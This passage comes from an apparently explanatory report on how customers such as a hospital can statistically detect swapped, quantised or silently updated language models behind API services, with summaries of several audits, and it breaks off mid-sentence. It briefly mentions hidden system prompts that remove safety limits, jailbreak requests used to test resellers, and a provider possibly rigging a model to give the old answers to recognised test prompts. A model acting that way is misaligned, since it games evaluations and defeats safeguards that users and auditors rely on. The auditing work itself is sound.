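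MMD² measures how far apart two models are, which helps a checker decide whether a difference is worth acting on. Gao and colleagues put the distance between Llama-3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, at 0.03. A service that claims to run Llama-3 8B but is 0.03 away from it is as far off as GPT-3.5 Turbo. But distance is a poor guide to quality, because two models can fail equally often while giving very different wrong answers. On a set of programming problems, distance explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between two services.

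### When only some answers come from another model

An operator may send only some requests to a cheaper model, which makes the service a mixture like the one that Anthropic's routing error produced. Let q be the share of answers that come from the cheaper model. MMD² depends on how often each token appears at each position. Let μ_ref and μ_alt be the lists of these frequencies for the two models. The mixture's frequencies differ from the reference model's by

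(1 − q)μ_ref + qμ_alt − μ_ref = q(μ_alt − μ_ref)

MMD² is the squared length of this difference, so replacing only a share q of the answers multiplies it by q². At q = 0.2, only 4% of it remains. In the fracture example, the service would answer "yes" 86% of the time, instead of 70% when every answer is replaced, and MMD² would fall from 0.08 to 0.0032.

The noise in the estimate is roughly inversely proportional to the number of answers, so the hospital needs about 1/q² times as many answers to keep the same power. At q = 0.2, a test that used 250 answers would need about 6,250.

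The label test for classifiers works better than a distribution test when the operator sends only some inputs to another model. One wrong label is strong evidence that a classifier with no random step has been changed, while a distribution test must detect a small shift among answers that vary anyway. The label test still needs more inputs in this case. If the operator sends a fifth of the scans to another model, the chance that a sensitive scan's label changes falls from 0.4 to 0.08, and the hospital needs 36 scans instead of 6.

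### One answer per prompt

Asking a service the same question ten times is unusual, and an operator might notice. Zhu and colleagues designed a test that sends each prompt only once and uses prompts from real conversations. The test runs mostly on the hospital's own copy of the model, where extra answers are easy to get.

1. For each of 100 prompts, the hospital obtains one answer from the deployed model and 100 from the reference model.
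2. The reference model ranks every possible token at each position by probability, with 1 for the most probable. An answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. An answer whose four tokens rank 1, 1, 3 and 2 scores (0 + 0 + 1.10 + 0.69)/4 = 0.45.
3. The hospital finds where the deployed model's score falls among the 100 reference scores. If 83 of them are lower, the result is r = 0.83. A random number settles any ties.
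4. The hospital tests whether the 100 values of r are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the two models are the same, the deployed model's answer is another draw from the same distribution, so r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the deployed model chooses improbable tokens too often, the values of r cluster near 1.

The final step uses the Cramér–von Mises statistic, which compares the values of r, in ascending order, with evenly spaced ones:

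ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

Here n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value. With four prompts, the evenly spaced values are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Results of 0.10, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90 give ω² = 0.02, which is consistent with an honest service. Results of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give ω² = 0.61. With an honest service, ω² exceeds about 0.46 only 5% of the time, so the hospital would reject the second set.

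Zhu and colleagues compared this test with the MMD test, giving each test 100 answers from the service. They measured each test's power for every share of replaced answers from 0 to 1 and took the average. Even an excellent test can't average 1, because it has almost no replaced answers to detect when the share is close to 0.

| Change | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B at 4 bits | 0.642 | 0.625 |
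| Mistral 7B at 4 bits | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2 9B at 4 bits | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2 3B at 8 bits | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B at 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma-2 9B at 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Hidden system prompts that remove safety limits | 0.858 to 0.895 | 0.753 to 0.816 |

The rank-based test was better at detecting 4-bit weights and hidden instructions in these conversations. Neither test detected 8-bit weights well. The rank-based test scored 0.049 for Mistral and Gemma, which is no better than chance.

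The rank-based test's advantage also depends on the prompts. On programming tasks, the MMD test detected the 4-bit version of Gemma slightly more often than the rank-based test, although both did poorly. The hospital should measure the power again using de-identified radiology reports as prompts, since figures from general conversation may not apply.

Ordinary hardware differences can also affect the results. Zhu and colleagues ran the same three models on another type of Nvidia GPU. An ideal test would have raised a false alarm in 5% of trials, but the rank-based test did so in 5.8% to 9.4%, and the MMD test in 8.4% to 14.2%. A hospital that wants an actual false alarm rate of 5% should therefore set the threshold using runs of the original model on the kinds of hardware the operator might use.

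The test was not tried against an operator who knew exactly how it worked. Like the MMD test, it discards information when it summarises each answer, so a changed model could pass if the scores don't capture the change.

### One token per answer

An even simpler test uses answers of a single token. The hospital chooses prompts for which the reference model's top tokens have nearly equal probabilities, sends each one to the service many times and counts the answers. If it has the reference model's weights, it can calculate the expected probabilities exactly in one pass per prompt, so only the service's answers contain sampling noise.

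Suppose the reference model completes a sentence with "left" 50% of the time and the deployed model does so 55% of the time. The hospital needs about 780 answers for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at a false alarm rate of 5%. Detecting a shift of ten percentage points would take about a quarter as many. A prompt to which the reference model almost always gives the same answer would usually be less informative, because a small change in the scores barely changes the probabilities.

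The three designs use their budgets differently. The table counts only the answers, but services usually charge for prompts too, so the single-token test is cheap only if its prompts are short.

| Test | Requests to the service | Most output tokens | Work on the hospital's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD test, as Gao and colleagues ran it | 250 | 12,500 | At least 250 answers |
| Rank-based test | 100 | 3,000 | 10,000 answers, plus scoring |
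| Single-token test, in the example above | 780 | 780 | One pass per prompt |

Even a fairly accurate test can raise mostly false alarms if few services run the wrong model. Suppose a single-token test wrongly rejects 8% of honest services and wrongly accepts 8% of services running the wrong model. If 50 of 1,000 services run the wrong model, the test would flag 46 of them and 76 of the 950 honest services, so about three in five alarms would be false. The hospital could use such a test to decide which services deserve a longer examination.

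### The same model or the nearest one?

The tests above check whether two models are the same. Other methods, often called fingerprinting, estimate which model on a list most likely wrote the answers. LLMmap, for example, sends prompts that different models tend to answer in distinctive ways, then looks for the known model that best matches the replies.

Asking which known model a service most resembles and asking whether it matches the original exactly can give different answers. Suppose the operator serves a 4-bit version of the hospital's summarising model. A fingerprinting method may correctly name the original as the closest match, and the hospital might take this to mean that the model is unchanged. An equality test could show that the service differs from the original, but not what the operator was running. Zhu and colleagues point out that developers design fingerprints to survive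 retraining and changes in deployment, because they are usually used to establish where a model came from. That makes them unsuitable for detecting small alterations. A method that must choose from a list can also name the wrong model if the right one is missing.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial services that claim to offer well-known commercial models, used both approaches. Its equality tests compared eight model configurations' answers to mathematics, science and safety questions with those from the official services. The results broadly agreed with LLMmap's and also revealed differences in behaviour that the identity check had missed. According to the study, passing doesn't prove that a service is honest, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

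A method called AgentProv uses another kind of test input, for models that can use tools. For example, a model with access to a calculator and a patient database has to decide which to use and what to send it. Two models might make different choices even if their written answers look alike.

### Why other results look worse

Cai and colleagues tried several black-box methods for detecting substituted models, with poor results. Text classifiers trained to tell a quantised model's answers from the original's were right only about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Asking a model for its name doesn't help either, since a quantised version usually gives the same name. Exact comparison of greedy answers also failed, because the complete lack of matches described earlier could have come from either substitution or ordinary numerical differences.

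The classifiers' failure is consistent with Gao and colleagues' success with many 4-bit models, because a classifier labels one answer at a time, while an equality test pools hundreds. Suppose a classifier labels 52% of a quantised model's answers as quantised, but also 48% of the original's. A single label is almost useless, but counting the labels over about 970 answers would detect the change with a power of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Pooling would not help if the classifier were right exactly half the time.

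Cai and colleagues at first considered log probabilities the more promising evidence where a service provides them. In the revised version of their study, they conclude that log probabilities vary too much across hardware and software to verify a commercial service, and that tests on text take many queries and miss subtle substitutions.

The conclusion about text fits the results for 8-bit weights and for cases where only a small share of answers was replaced. It is too broad for 4-bit weights, which the MMD test often detected with 250 short answers, and for swaps between unrelated models.

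### Before blaming the model

An equality test compares everything that affects the answers, including the temperature, the system prompt and the chat template, so a rejection could mean that the hospital set up its own copy incorrectly. Gao and colleagues avoided one such mistake by checking how many prompt tokens each service reported. The standard Llama-3.1 template, which includes the current date, gave a different count. The older Llama-3 template matched, so they used it for their reference answers.

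The hospital can make the same check before it tests the operator's answers. It should also confirm the temperature and look for formatting differences, such as a missing space. If the services still differ, it can repeat the test with new prompts and a stricter threshold, such as a false alarm rate of 1%. A second rejection would justify asking the operator for its server configuration and logs.

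## How can a silent change be noticed without a copy of the original?

Suppose the hospital also uses a closed commercial model to draft discharge letters. Without a reference copy, the hospital can only compare today's answers with a baseline of answers it saved earlier.

Such a comparison can show that something has changed since the hospital collected the baseline, but not that the baseline came from the approved model. If the provider swapped the model on Monday and the hospital saved its baseline on Tuesday, later comparisons would not detect the swap. The hospital should therefore collect the baseline during the approval tests, using the same account and settings.

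### Tracking log probabilities

The cheapest method uses the log probabilities that some services return. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent each service the letter "x" and asked for one token of output, together with the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. Rounding makes these numbers fluctuate between requests, so the method averages them over many requests. For m tokens, it then computes

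S = (1/m) Σᵢ |new averageᵢ − old averageᵢ|

Suppose three tokens had average log probabilities of −0.50, −1.60 and −2.80 in the baseline and have −0.62, −1.45 and −2.77 now. The absolute differences are 0.12, 0.15 and 0.03, so their mean, S, is 0.10. A permutation test, like the one for MMD, estimates how often chance alone would produce a value at least that large.

To measure how well log-probability tracking detects small changes, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models by training them briefly, removing weights or adding noise. They scored each test by its AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher test score than an unchanged one (0.5 is no better than guessing). Log-probability tracking reached 0.915, and a year of hourly sampling would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1 prices. On the same basis, a test with 100 algebra questions reached 0.878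 and would cost $332, while the MMD test reached 0.670 and would cost $146. Training through a small adapter was harder to detect. In one model, a single step of adapter training moved the weights about 1/3,000 as far as a step of ordinary training.

The same researchers then tracked 189 commercial endpoints (a model at a particular provider) every hour for more than four months in 2025 and flagged 37 suspected changes. All but three affected open-weight models. None of the four providers whose responses they describe confirmed a specific change. Two didn't reply, and two declined to give details, though one of those said it makes changes regularly.

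Their alarm compared each 24-hour window with the one before, so it could take about a day to register a change. It also went off only when S exceeded 1.0, meaning the tokens' probabilities had typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. This threshold avoids many false alarms but misses much smaller changes that the laboratory test could detect. Comparing neighbouring days can also miss gradual drift, which a fixed baseline would reveal.

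The main obstacle is access. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

### Prompts with two nearly tied answers

A second method needs no reference copy and, like the single-token test described earlier, uses only the first token of each answer. It runs at temperatures near 0 and relies on *border inputs*, prompts for which the model's two highest-scoring tokens are almost tied. Suppose the two are exactly tied, and a small change to the model raises one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to only 50.2%. At 0.01 it rises to 73%, and at 0.001 to more than 99.99%. At low temperatures, a prompt that used to produce either of two first tokens can therefore produce almost only one of them after a tiny change to the model.

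*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, a method based on this effect. It sends very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce different answers as border inputs. Limited numerical precision and the varying batches on a shared server make ties common enough to find, although exact ties should otherwise be rare. With up to 2,000 prompts per endpoint, the search found at least one border input on 78% of 131 endpoints. It failed on two because they hid the model's reasoning, including the first token.

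B3IT then collects 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a baseline. Each later check collects three answers per input and measures how much each answer's share has changed. Three answers to one input are weak evidence, because an unchanged model that is evenly split between two answers gives the same one three times 25% of the time. If the five inputs vary independently, this happens on all of them only 0.1% of the time.

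In laboratory tests, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The best competing method that used only text cost $67 and reached 0.88. B3IT still scored 0.87 when the only change was a single training step on one example.

In a live trial, B3IT checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and detected lasting changes on eight. A change counted only if the answers stayed different for at least four days, so confirmation was slow. One change matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI that requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 now went to a different model with 14 billion weights. Two others may reflect a similar redirection of a DeepSeek model. The remaining five have no known explanation.

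### Fixed prompts compared over time

Border inputs suit one model and may stop working after it changes, so the checker may have to search again. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, instead use the same prompts for every model. Each fingerprint takes 800 requests of a few tokens each. Software converts every answer into a vector, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. For each prompt, the method then calculates the *energy distance* between the old answers X and the new answers Y:

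2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

X′ and Y′ are second answers from the same sets as X and Y, and the double bars mean the distance between two vectors. Like MMD², the result is 0 if the two distributions match. In the earlier example, where "yes" to the fracture question falls from 90% to 70%, the result is also 0.08 if "yes" and "no" are one unit apart. The method adds up the results for all prompts and uses a permutation test to get a p-value.

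Leshin and colleagues ran a model themselves, took a fingerprint of it every hour, and tested five kinds of change. The first fingerprint after the change was enough to detect a switch to a different model family, a newer version, different inference software or 8-bit weights. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints to detect. They published only one example of each kind of change, so the results don't show how often the method misses one.

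In November 2025, the method flagged one commercial provider of the open-weight model Kimi-K2 at nearly every fingerprint, but raised no alarms for the model's own developer. In December, another provider, Parasail, confirmed that an alarm had coincided with a move to different hardware after a machine failed. The alarm had correctly detected a change, but it didn't show that anyone had changed the weights.

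| Method | What the service must return | Requests per check | Delay in the experiments | Hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | 1, averaged over a day | About a day | $0.14 at GPT-4.1 prices |
| B3IT | The first token | 15 | Four days to confirm a change, with daily checks | $2.20 at GPT-4.1 prices |
| Behavioral Fingerprints | Short text | 800 | One hour for most changes, 18 for a small temperature change | About 7 million short requests |

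### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

False alarms add up with repeated tests, as they do when the hospital rechecks an operator's answers. If the hospital tests weekly at a 5% false alarm rate, it can expect 52 × 0.05 = 2.6 false alarms a year from a service that never changes. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%.

A common monitoring practice is to repeat a significance test at the 5% level on the latest results whenever a new result arrives. In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), this practice raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

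The hospital could divide the 5% among the year's 52 tests and raise an alarm only when p is below about 0.001. This keeps the yearly chance of a false alarm at or below 5%. But the hospital has to fix the number of tests in advance, and a small change might not produce such a low p-value in any week.

### Adding up the evidence with e-values

An *e-value* is a measure of evidence that can accumulate from week to week. It is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 if nothing has changed. The hospital multiplies the weekly e-values and raises an alarm when the product reaches 1/α, where α is the chance of a false alarm it will accept. For α = 5%, the limit is 20.

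This works like a series of fair bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, someone who starts with £1 and reinvests everything has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. This limit, known as Ville's inequality, holds no matter when they stop betting. The hospital can therefore check the product every week and raise an alarm at £20, while keeping its overall false alarm rate at or below 5%.

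One way to turn a p-value into an e-value is e = 1/(2√p). If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average of e is exactly 1. The table shows five weeks of invented results.

| Week | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 2.50 | 1.47 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 3.54 | 5.21 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 5.00 | 26.0 |

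An ordinary 5% test would have raised an alarm in week 3. The running product doesn't pass 20 until week 5, after three suspicious results in a row. If week 3 had been a fluke, it would probably have fallen again.

Multiplying the e-values is valid only if each one has an expected value of at most 1 given all the earlier results. Comparing every week's answers with the same small baseline can violate this condition, because an unrepresentative baseline lowers all the later p-values. A large baseline reduces the problem.

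A long quiet period also makes this monitor slow to detect a later change. After a typical year without changes, the product in this example would have fallen to about 1/23,000. If a change then gave p = 0.01 every week, the product would need nine weeks to reach 20, instead of two weeks from a fresh start. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) discusses *e-detectors*, which avoid this delay. In one version, the product restarts from 1 whenever it falls below 1. The limit then controls the average time between false alarms rather than the chance of ever having one. With a limit of 520, a hospital that tests weekly would go at least ten years on average before a false alarm, and it would detect the same change in about four weeks.

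Many organisations monitor quality by asking a second language model to grade the answers. If the grades fall, either model may have changed. To tell which, Li has the grader regularly rescore a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. A change in the main model can't affect those answers, so if their scores move, the grader has changed. When Li replaced one grader with another version, the method detected this in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the main model. When he gave the grader stricter instructions, the method identified the cause correctly in 110 of 120 runs.

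### Does the name still refer to the model that was tested?

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) argues that ordinary maintenance can make a test result unusable even if nobody cheats. The statement "this model passed our safety test" contains two claims: that some configuration passed the test, and that the model's name still refers to that configuration. A provider can change so much under one name, and may give different users different versions, that the first claim can remain true while nobody outside the company can establish the second.

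In April 2025, for example, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o too agreeable, and the company withdrew the update within four days. The model's name stayed the same, so researchers who had tested the model shortly before the update couldn't tell whether their results still applied.

Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether dated versions solve the problem by examining a code that OpenAI returned with each answer to identify the configuration behind it. They sent the same prompt with the same settings to six model names, four of them dated, and collected 69,600 codes between March and May 2026. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and no code accounted for more than 18.8% of a name's answers. They conclude that even dated names don't lead to one stable configuration.

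OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the code covers, so a new code in the experiment could mean new weights or only another group of servers. OpenAI also now marks the code as deprecated. The codes provide some evidence in favour of dated names, because the four dated versions shared no codes. The undated name "gpt-4o" shared 121 of its 137 codes with the August 2024 version, which fits OpenAI's statement that the name pointed to that version.

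Log-probability tracking found no change in that August 2024 version between June and December 2025. This result suggests that a service can change its configuration code constantly without large changes in its answers, although the tracking covered an earlier period and small changes did not trigger the alarm.

### What providers promise about dated versions

According to *Silent Updates* (2026), a study of nine providers' documentation, Anthropic says that its aliases "update over time", and Google says that its automatically updated alias always points to the latest stable model. All nine providers offered model names with dates or version numbers, but only five documented a version that customers could pin, and only two published a central list of where each alias currently points.

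A model name without a date can still refer to a fixed version. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) quotes Anthropic's promise that it "does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID", which also covers the undated names of its Claude 4.6 models. The study still measured a change under one of these names. One component of the model's bias halved while another stayed exactly the same, and the model's tendency to reason before answering also changed. Anthropic may have kept its promise, since the software that serves the model could have changed instead, but customers can't choose to stay on one version of that software.

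Other evidence on fixed versions is mixed. *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?* (2026) repeated 164 programming tasks on a dated version of GPT-5.4 after about three months. The outcome was the same for 97.6% of the tasks, while one improved and three newly failed. Such small differences can arise without any update. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), rerunning a grading task on a fixed version changed 3.57% of the verdicts for one Claude Sonnet model and 5.16% for another.

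*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) tracked the length of answers from 40 supposedly frozen models and classed only eight as stable. However, the other 32 didn't necessarily change. One dated version of Claude 3 Haiku was not classed as stable, with a trend of −1.1% a month, but the standard error was also 1.1 points, so the trend could easily be chance.

Dated names are therefore worth using, but the hospital still needs its own baseline. It should also keep some test prompts secret. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that a provider could adjust a new configuration to give the old answers to prompts it recognises. They suggest publishing some prompts, so that others can repeat the check, and keeping a private set that is rotated. The hospital has to collect baseline answers to the private prompts at the start, because it can't get the original model's answers after a change.

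A version number in the programming interface also doesn't show whether the chat website has changed. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked Grok 4, a model from xAI, to score the same pseudo-scientific claim on two occasions two weeks apart in October 2025. On the website, the average score rose from 33.2 to 71.0 without any documented version change, while the average through the programming interface stayed at 24.8.

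On six days in September 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 reported a different knowledge cutoff in its chat interface. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) found that its comments were also longer on exactly those days, averaging 82.5 instead of 71.0 on the study's measure of length. A model's statements about itself are unreliable, but the two changes together suggest that users received a different model or configuration. If the hospital's doctors write their letters on a chat website, the hospital's monitor has to send the test prompts there too.

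## How often do audits of commercial services find a mismatch?

In most published audits, researchers flagged between about a fifth and nearly all of the commercial services they tested. The result depends on which services they tested, what baseline they used and how sensitive the test was. Nobody has tested a random sample of the market, so these figures don't estimate how often an ordinary customer gets the wrong model.

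### Llama models in 2024

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints for four Llama models at nine providers. They compared each endpoint with Meta's published weights at 32-bit and 16-bit precision, and 11 of the 31 (35%) matched neither. With the test's 1% false alarm rate, fewer than one endpoint would fail by chance on average.

The failures were concentrated at a few companies. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, as did three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's four, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Azure, Deepinfra, Together AI and Anyscale passed every test. Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and says the team shared nothing with any provider before publication.

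The result also depended on the prompts. Among the endpoints for the two smaller models, three failed when prompted with Wikipedia passages, five with programming problems, and five with general instructions.

The test couldn't show why a service failed. Perplexity's answers were less varied than the reference model's, which could mean different weights or only a lower temperature. Some of the 20 passes may be wrong, because the test rarely detected 8-bit versions of some models. Together AI passed even though it disclosed that it used quantisation.

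### Unofficial resellers in 2025

*Real Money, Fake Models* examined a riskier part of the market, services that resell access to commercial models without documenting where they send requests. Their customers often can't afford the official price or live in countries the official companies don't serve.

The researchers began with 2,113 papers from two 2024 conferences that had public code. Of the 92 projects that called a language model through an API, 21 used such a reseller. The researchers then searched GitHub for the resellers' addresses and repeated the search with every new address they found. By 6 December 2025, they had identified 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. The operators of 15 services did not clearly identify themselves, and four of the 17 services closed before the researchers finished writing.

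An in-depth audit between September and December 2025 covered three of the services, chosen for their popularity, public access and range of models. Each service offered the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, making 24 endpoints. The baseline was each model's official service.

The LLMmap fingerprinting method matched 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) to a model other than the one advertised. Another three (12.5%) matched the advertised model, but their answers were at least 1.25 times as far from the stored fingerprint as the official service's answers.

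| Model the customer requested | Closest match | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, which doesn't reason before answering | 2 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash, a newer version | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o, a larger model | 1 |
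| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, a larger model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324, an older version | 1 |

Only the six endpoints in the first four rows appear to serve a cheaper model under a better model's name. The other five matched a model closely related to the one advertised, and in four cases the match was newer or larger. LLMmap may have confused related models, or the resellers may have used whichever version they had.

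Even LLMmap's most striking match, which identified two supposed GPT-5 endpoints as GLM-4-9B, is uncertain. The endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on competition mathematics, and according to the study, a model with 9 billion weights should do much worse. LLMmap may have been wrong, or the resellers may have sent different requests to different models.

The MMD test rejected equality in 40 of 66 comparisons. The rate varied widely between resellers: it did so in 19 of 22 comparisons at one and 7 of 22 at another. Price did not predict accuracy, but 24 endpoints are too few to rule out a modest link.

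### Accuracy, safety and intent

The worst medical results came from endpoints where LLMmap identified the right model. On MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through each of the three resellers. On legal questions, it scored 40 to 43 points lower through the resellers than through Google.

The researchers suggest that the resellers ran the genuine model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money. On MedQA, the three resellers agreed with the official answers between 49.57% and 49.65% of the time. A shared supplier or setting could explain why these rates are so close, but the study did not establish the cause.

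Models accessed through resellers gave more harmful answers than the official versions in some tests and less harmful answers in others. The researchers sent harmful requests designed to get past a model's safety training, and a second model scored how harmful the answers were. Under one type of attack, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 through Google but only 0.67 to 0.68 through the resellers, so anyone who tested it through a reseller would have underestimated the risk of the official version.

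Under another attack, GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 at one reseller and 0.02 at OpenAI. On a second set of requests, it scored 0.05 and 0.01. These differences are large in relative terms, but the sets contained 100 and 50 requests, so two more fully harmful answers per run at the reseller would explain either one.

The study distinguishes between different behaviour, evidence of another model, and intent. Lower accuracy shows that an endpoint doesn't reproduce the official service. A match with a specific other model is evidence, but not proof, that the other model answered. Neither result shows what the operator intended. The study uses the term "deceptive model claim" for cases where a service sells one model but its answers match another, and it says that the term does not establish intent, which someone who reads only the title could easily miss.

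### The same model from different hosts

OpenRouter, unlike these resellers, discloses which company handles each request. Several companies often host the same open-weight model there, so researchers can compare them.

In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models on OpenRouter for one-word answers, such as a random number or colour, and measured how often each answer came up. For 34 pairs of hosts that served the same model, the median distance between their answer frequencies was 0.227 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.140 for two halves of one model's answers and 0.463 for two different models.

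Ten of the 34 pairs (29%) were further apart than the closest 5% of different-model pairs. That limit is near the bottom of the range for different models, so Bruckner overstates the result when he describes these ten as differing more than two distinct models typically do. The most extreme pair, Llama-3.2-3B at Cloudflare and at Parasail, does fit his description, with a difference of 0.716. The comparison can't show which host was closer to Meta's original.

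Bruckner also found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was at a distance of only 0.141 from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B, about the same as between two samples from one model. Palmyra may therefore be based on Qwen, but this wouldn't be substitution if customers have always received the same Palmyra X5. Bruckner doesn't accuse anyone of fraud, and lists updated weights, authorised quantisation and caching as possible innocent causes of the anomalies he found.

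In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) also asked models for random numbers and strings, but flagged 14 of 15 pairs of hosts (93%) as different. They attribute the differences to quantisation and low-level GPU routines. Their figure is probably higher than Bruckner's because they looked for any reliable difference, while he looked for differences as large as those between models.

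In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran three tests on the same nine OpenRouter endpoints, using local copies of the open-weight models as the baseline. The MMD test rejected eight endpoints and the rank-based test rejected seven. Their own test, which compares the tools a model chooses, rejected two.

Hidden system prompts may explain part of the gap. Wang and colleagues compared the number of prompt tokens reported by 75 OpenRouter endpoints with the number that the official chat template should produce, and found a mismatch for 44% of them.

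Wang and colleagues then tested five small models with unchanged weights, adding only a system message that ranged from a single space to about 50 tokens. The MMD test rejected 10 of the 15 combinations, the rank-based test rejected eight, and the tool-choice test rejected one. They count all of these as false alarms because the weights were the same. But the hospital approved a model together with its settings, so it would consider an undisclosed system prompt a real mismatch.

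| Audit | Date | Sample | Baseline | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Summer 2024 | 31 Llama endpoints at nine providers | Meta's weights | 11 (35%) |
| *Real Money, Fake Models* | September to December 2025 | 24 endpoints at three resellers | Official services | 11 (46%) as another model, and three more for large deviations |
| Bruckner | July 2026 | 34 pairs of hosts | The other host | 10 (29%) |
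| Zhang and colleagues | Published July 2026 | 15 pairs of hosts | The other host | 14 (93%) |
| Wang and colleagues | Published 2026 | Nine open-weight endpoints | Local copies | Two, seven or eight, depending on the test |
| Wang and colleagues | Published 2026 | Nine OpenAI models through OpenRouter | OpenAI's own service | None, using the tool-choice test |

### Checks by the model's developer

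Moonshot AI, which develops the open-weight Kimi models, publishes a program for testing other hosts of these models. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the program sends each host the same conversations, checks when the model calls a tool and what it sends to that tool, and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own service.

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* gives results from 15 November 2025 for the model Kimi K2 Thinking. Moonshot's standard service made 1,958 tool calls, its Turbo service made 1,984, and the outside host Fireworks made 1,703. All the calls had a valid format, but Fireworks made 13% fewer than the standard service.

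Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says that differences between outside hosts and the official service are widespread, but doesn't say how many hosts differ. Users had reported odd benchmark scores, and the company traced many of them to incorrect decoding settings. Its expanded verifier therefore checks the settings first, then runs benchmarks that can expose particular faults. For example, long mathematics answers can reveal cache errors and quantisation damage that don't show up in short answers. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

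A host can get poor results even when it is trying to match the original. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to reproduce Moonshot's results for Kimi K2 using vLLM. Moonshot's service made 1,286 tool calls in 4,000 requests without a format error, but the first results from vLLM were very different. Cost-cutting doesn't explain the gap, since the aim was to match Moonshot's service.

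Moonshot also sells access to its models, so it competes with the hosts it tests. Those hosts can check its results because it has published most of the tests.

### When the baseline is wrong

A developer's own service may not match the weights it publishes. *API-TAIL* (2026), which examined 36 OpenRouter endpoints for two open-weight models, reports that a developer's own endpoint applied a presence penalty of about 1.5. This setting usually subtracts 1.5 from the score of every token that has already appeared. At a temperature of 1, that cuts the odds of repeating such a token, relative to a new one, by a factor of about 4.5. An auditor who compared the service with the published weights, run without the penalty, could flag a mismatch.

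The official service can also break. The routing error that Anthropic described in September 2025 affected up to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests on its own service, but never more than 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock or 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. An auditor who used Anthropic's service as the baseline during the worst hour might have flagged Amazon Bedrock, even though the fault was mainly in Anthropic's service.

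An audit could also have missed the error, because under the q² rule described earlier, replacing 16% of the answers produces only 2.6% of the MMD² of a complete replacement. Yet about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted.

The fault that produced stray Thai and Chinese characters affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Anthropic confirmed the compiler bug in Haiku 3.5 but couldn't reproduce it in Sonnet 4. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations had run before and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic's tests missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

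### How much a single alarm shows

As in the earlier single-token example, most alarms are false if substitution is rare. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 endpoints, of which 10 (1%) serve a different model, using a test with 95% power and a 5% false alarm rate. On average, the test flags 9.5 of the 10 substituted endpoints and 49.5 of the other 990, so only 16% of the 59 alarms are correct.

In general, the share of alarms that are right is

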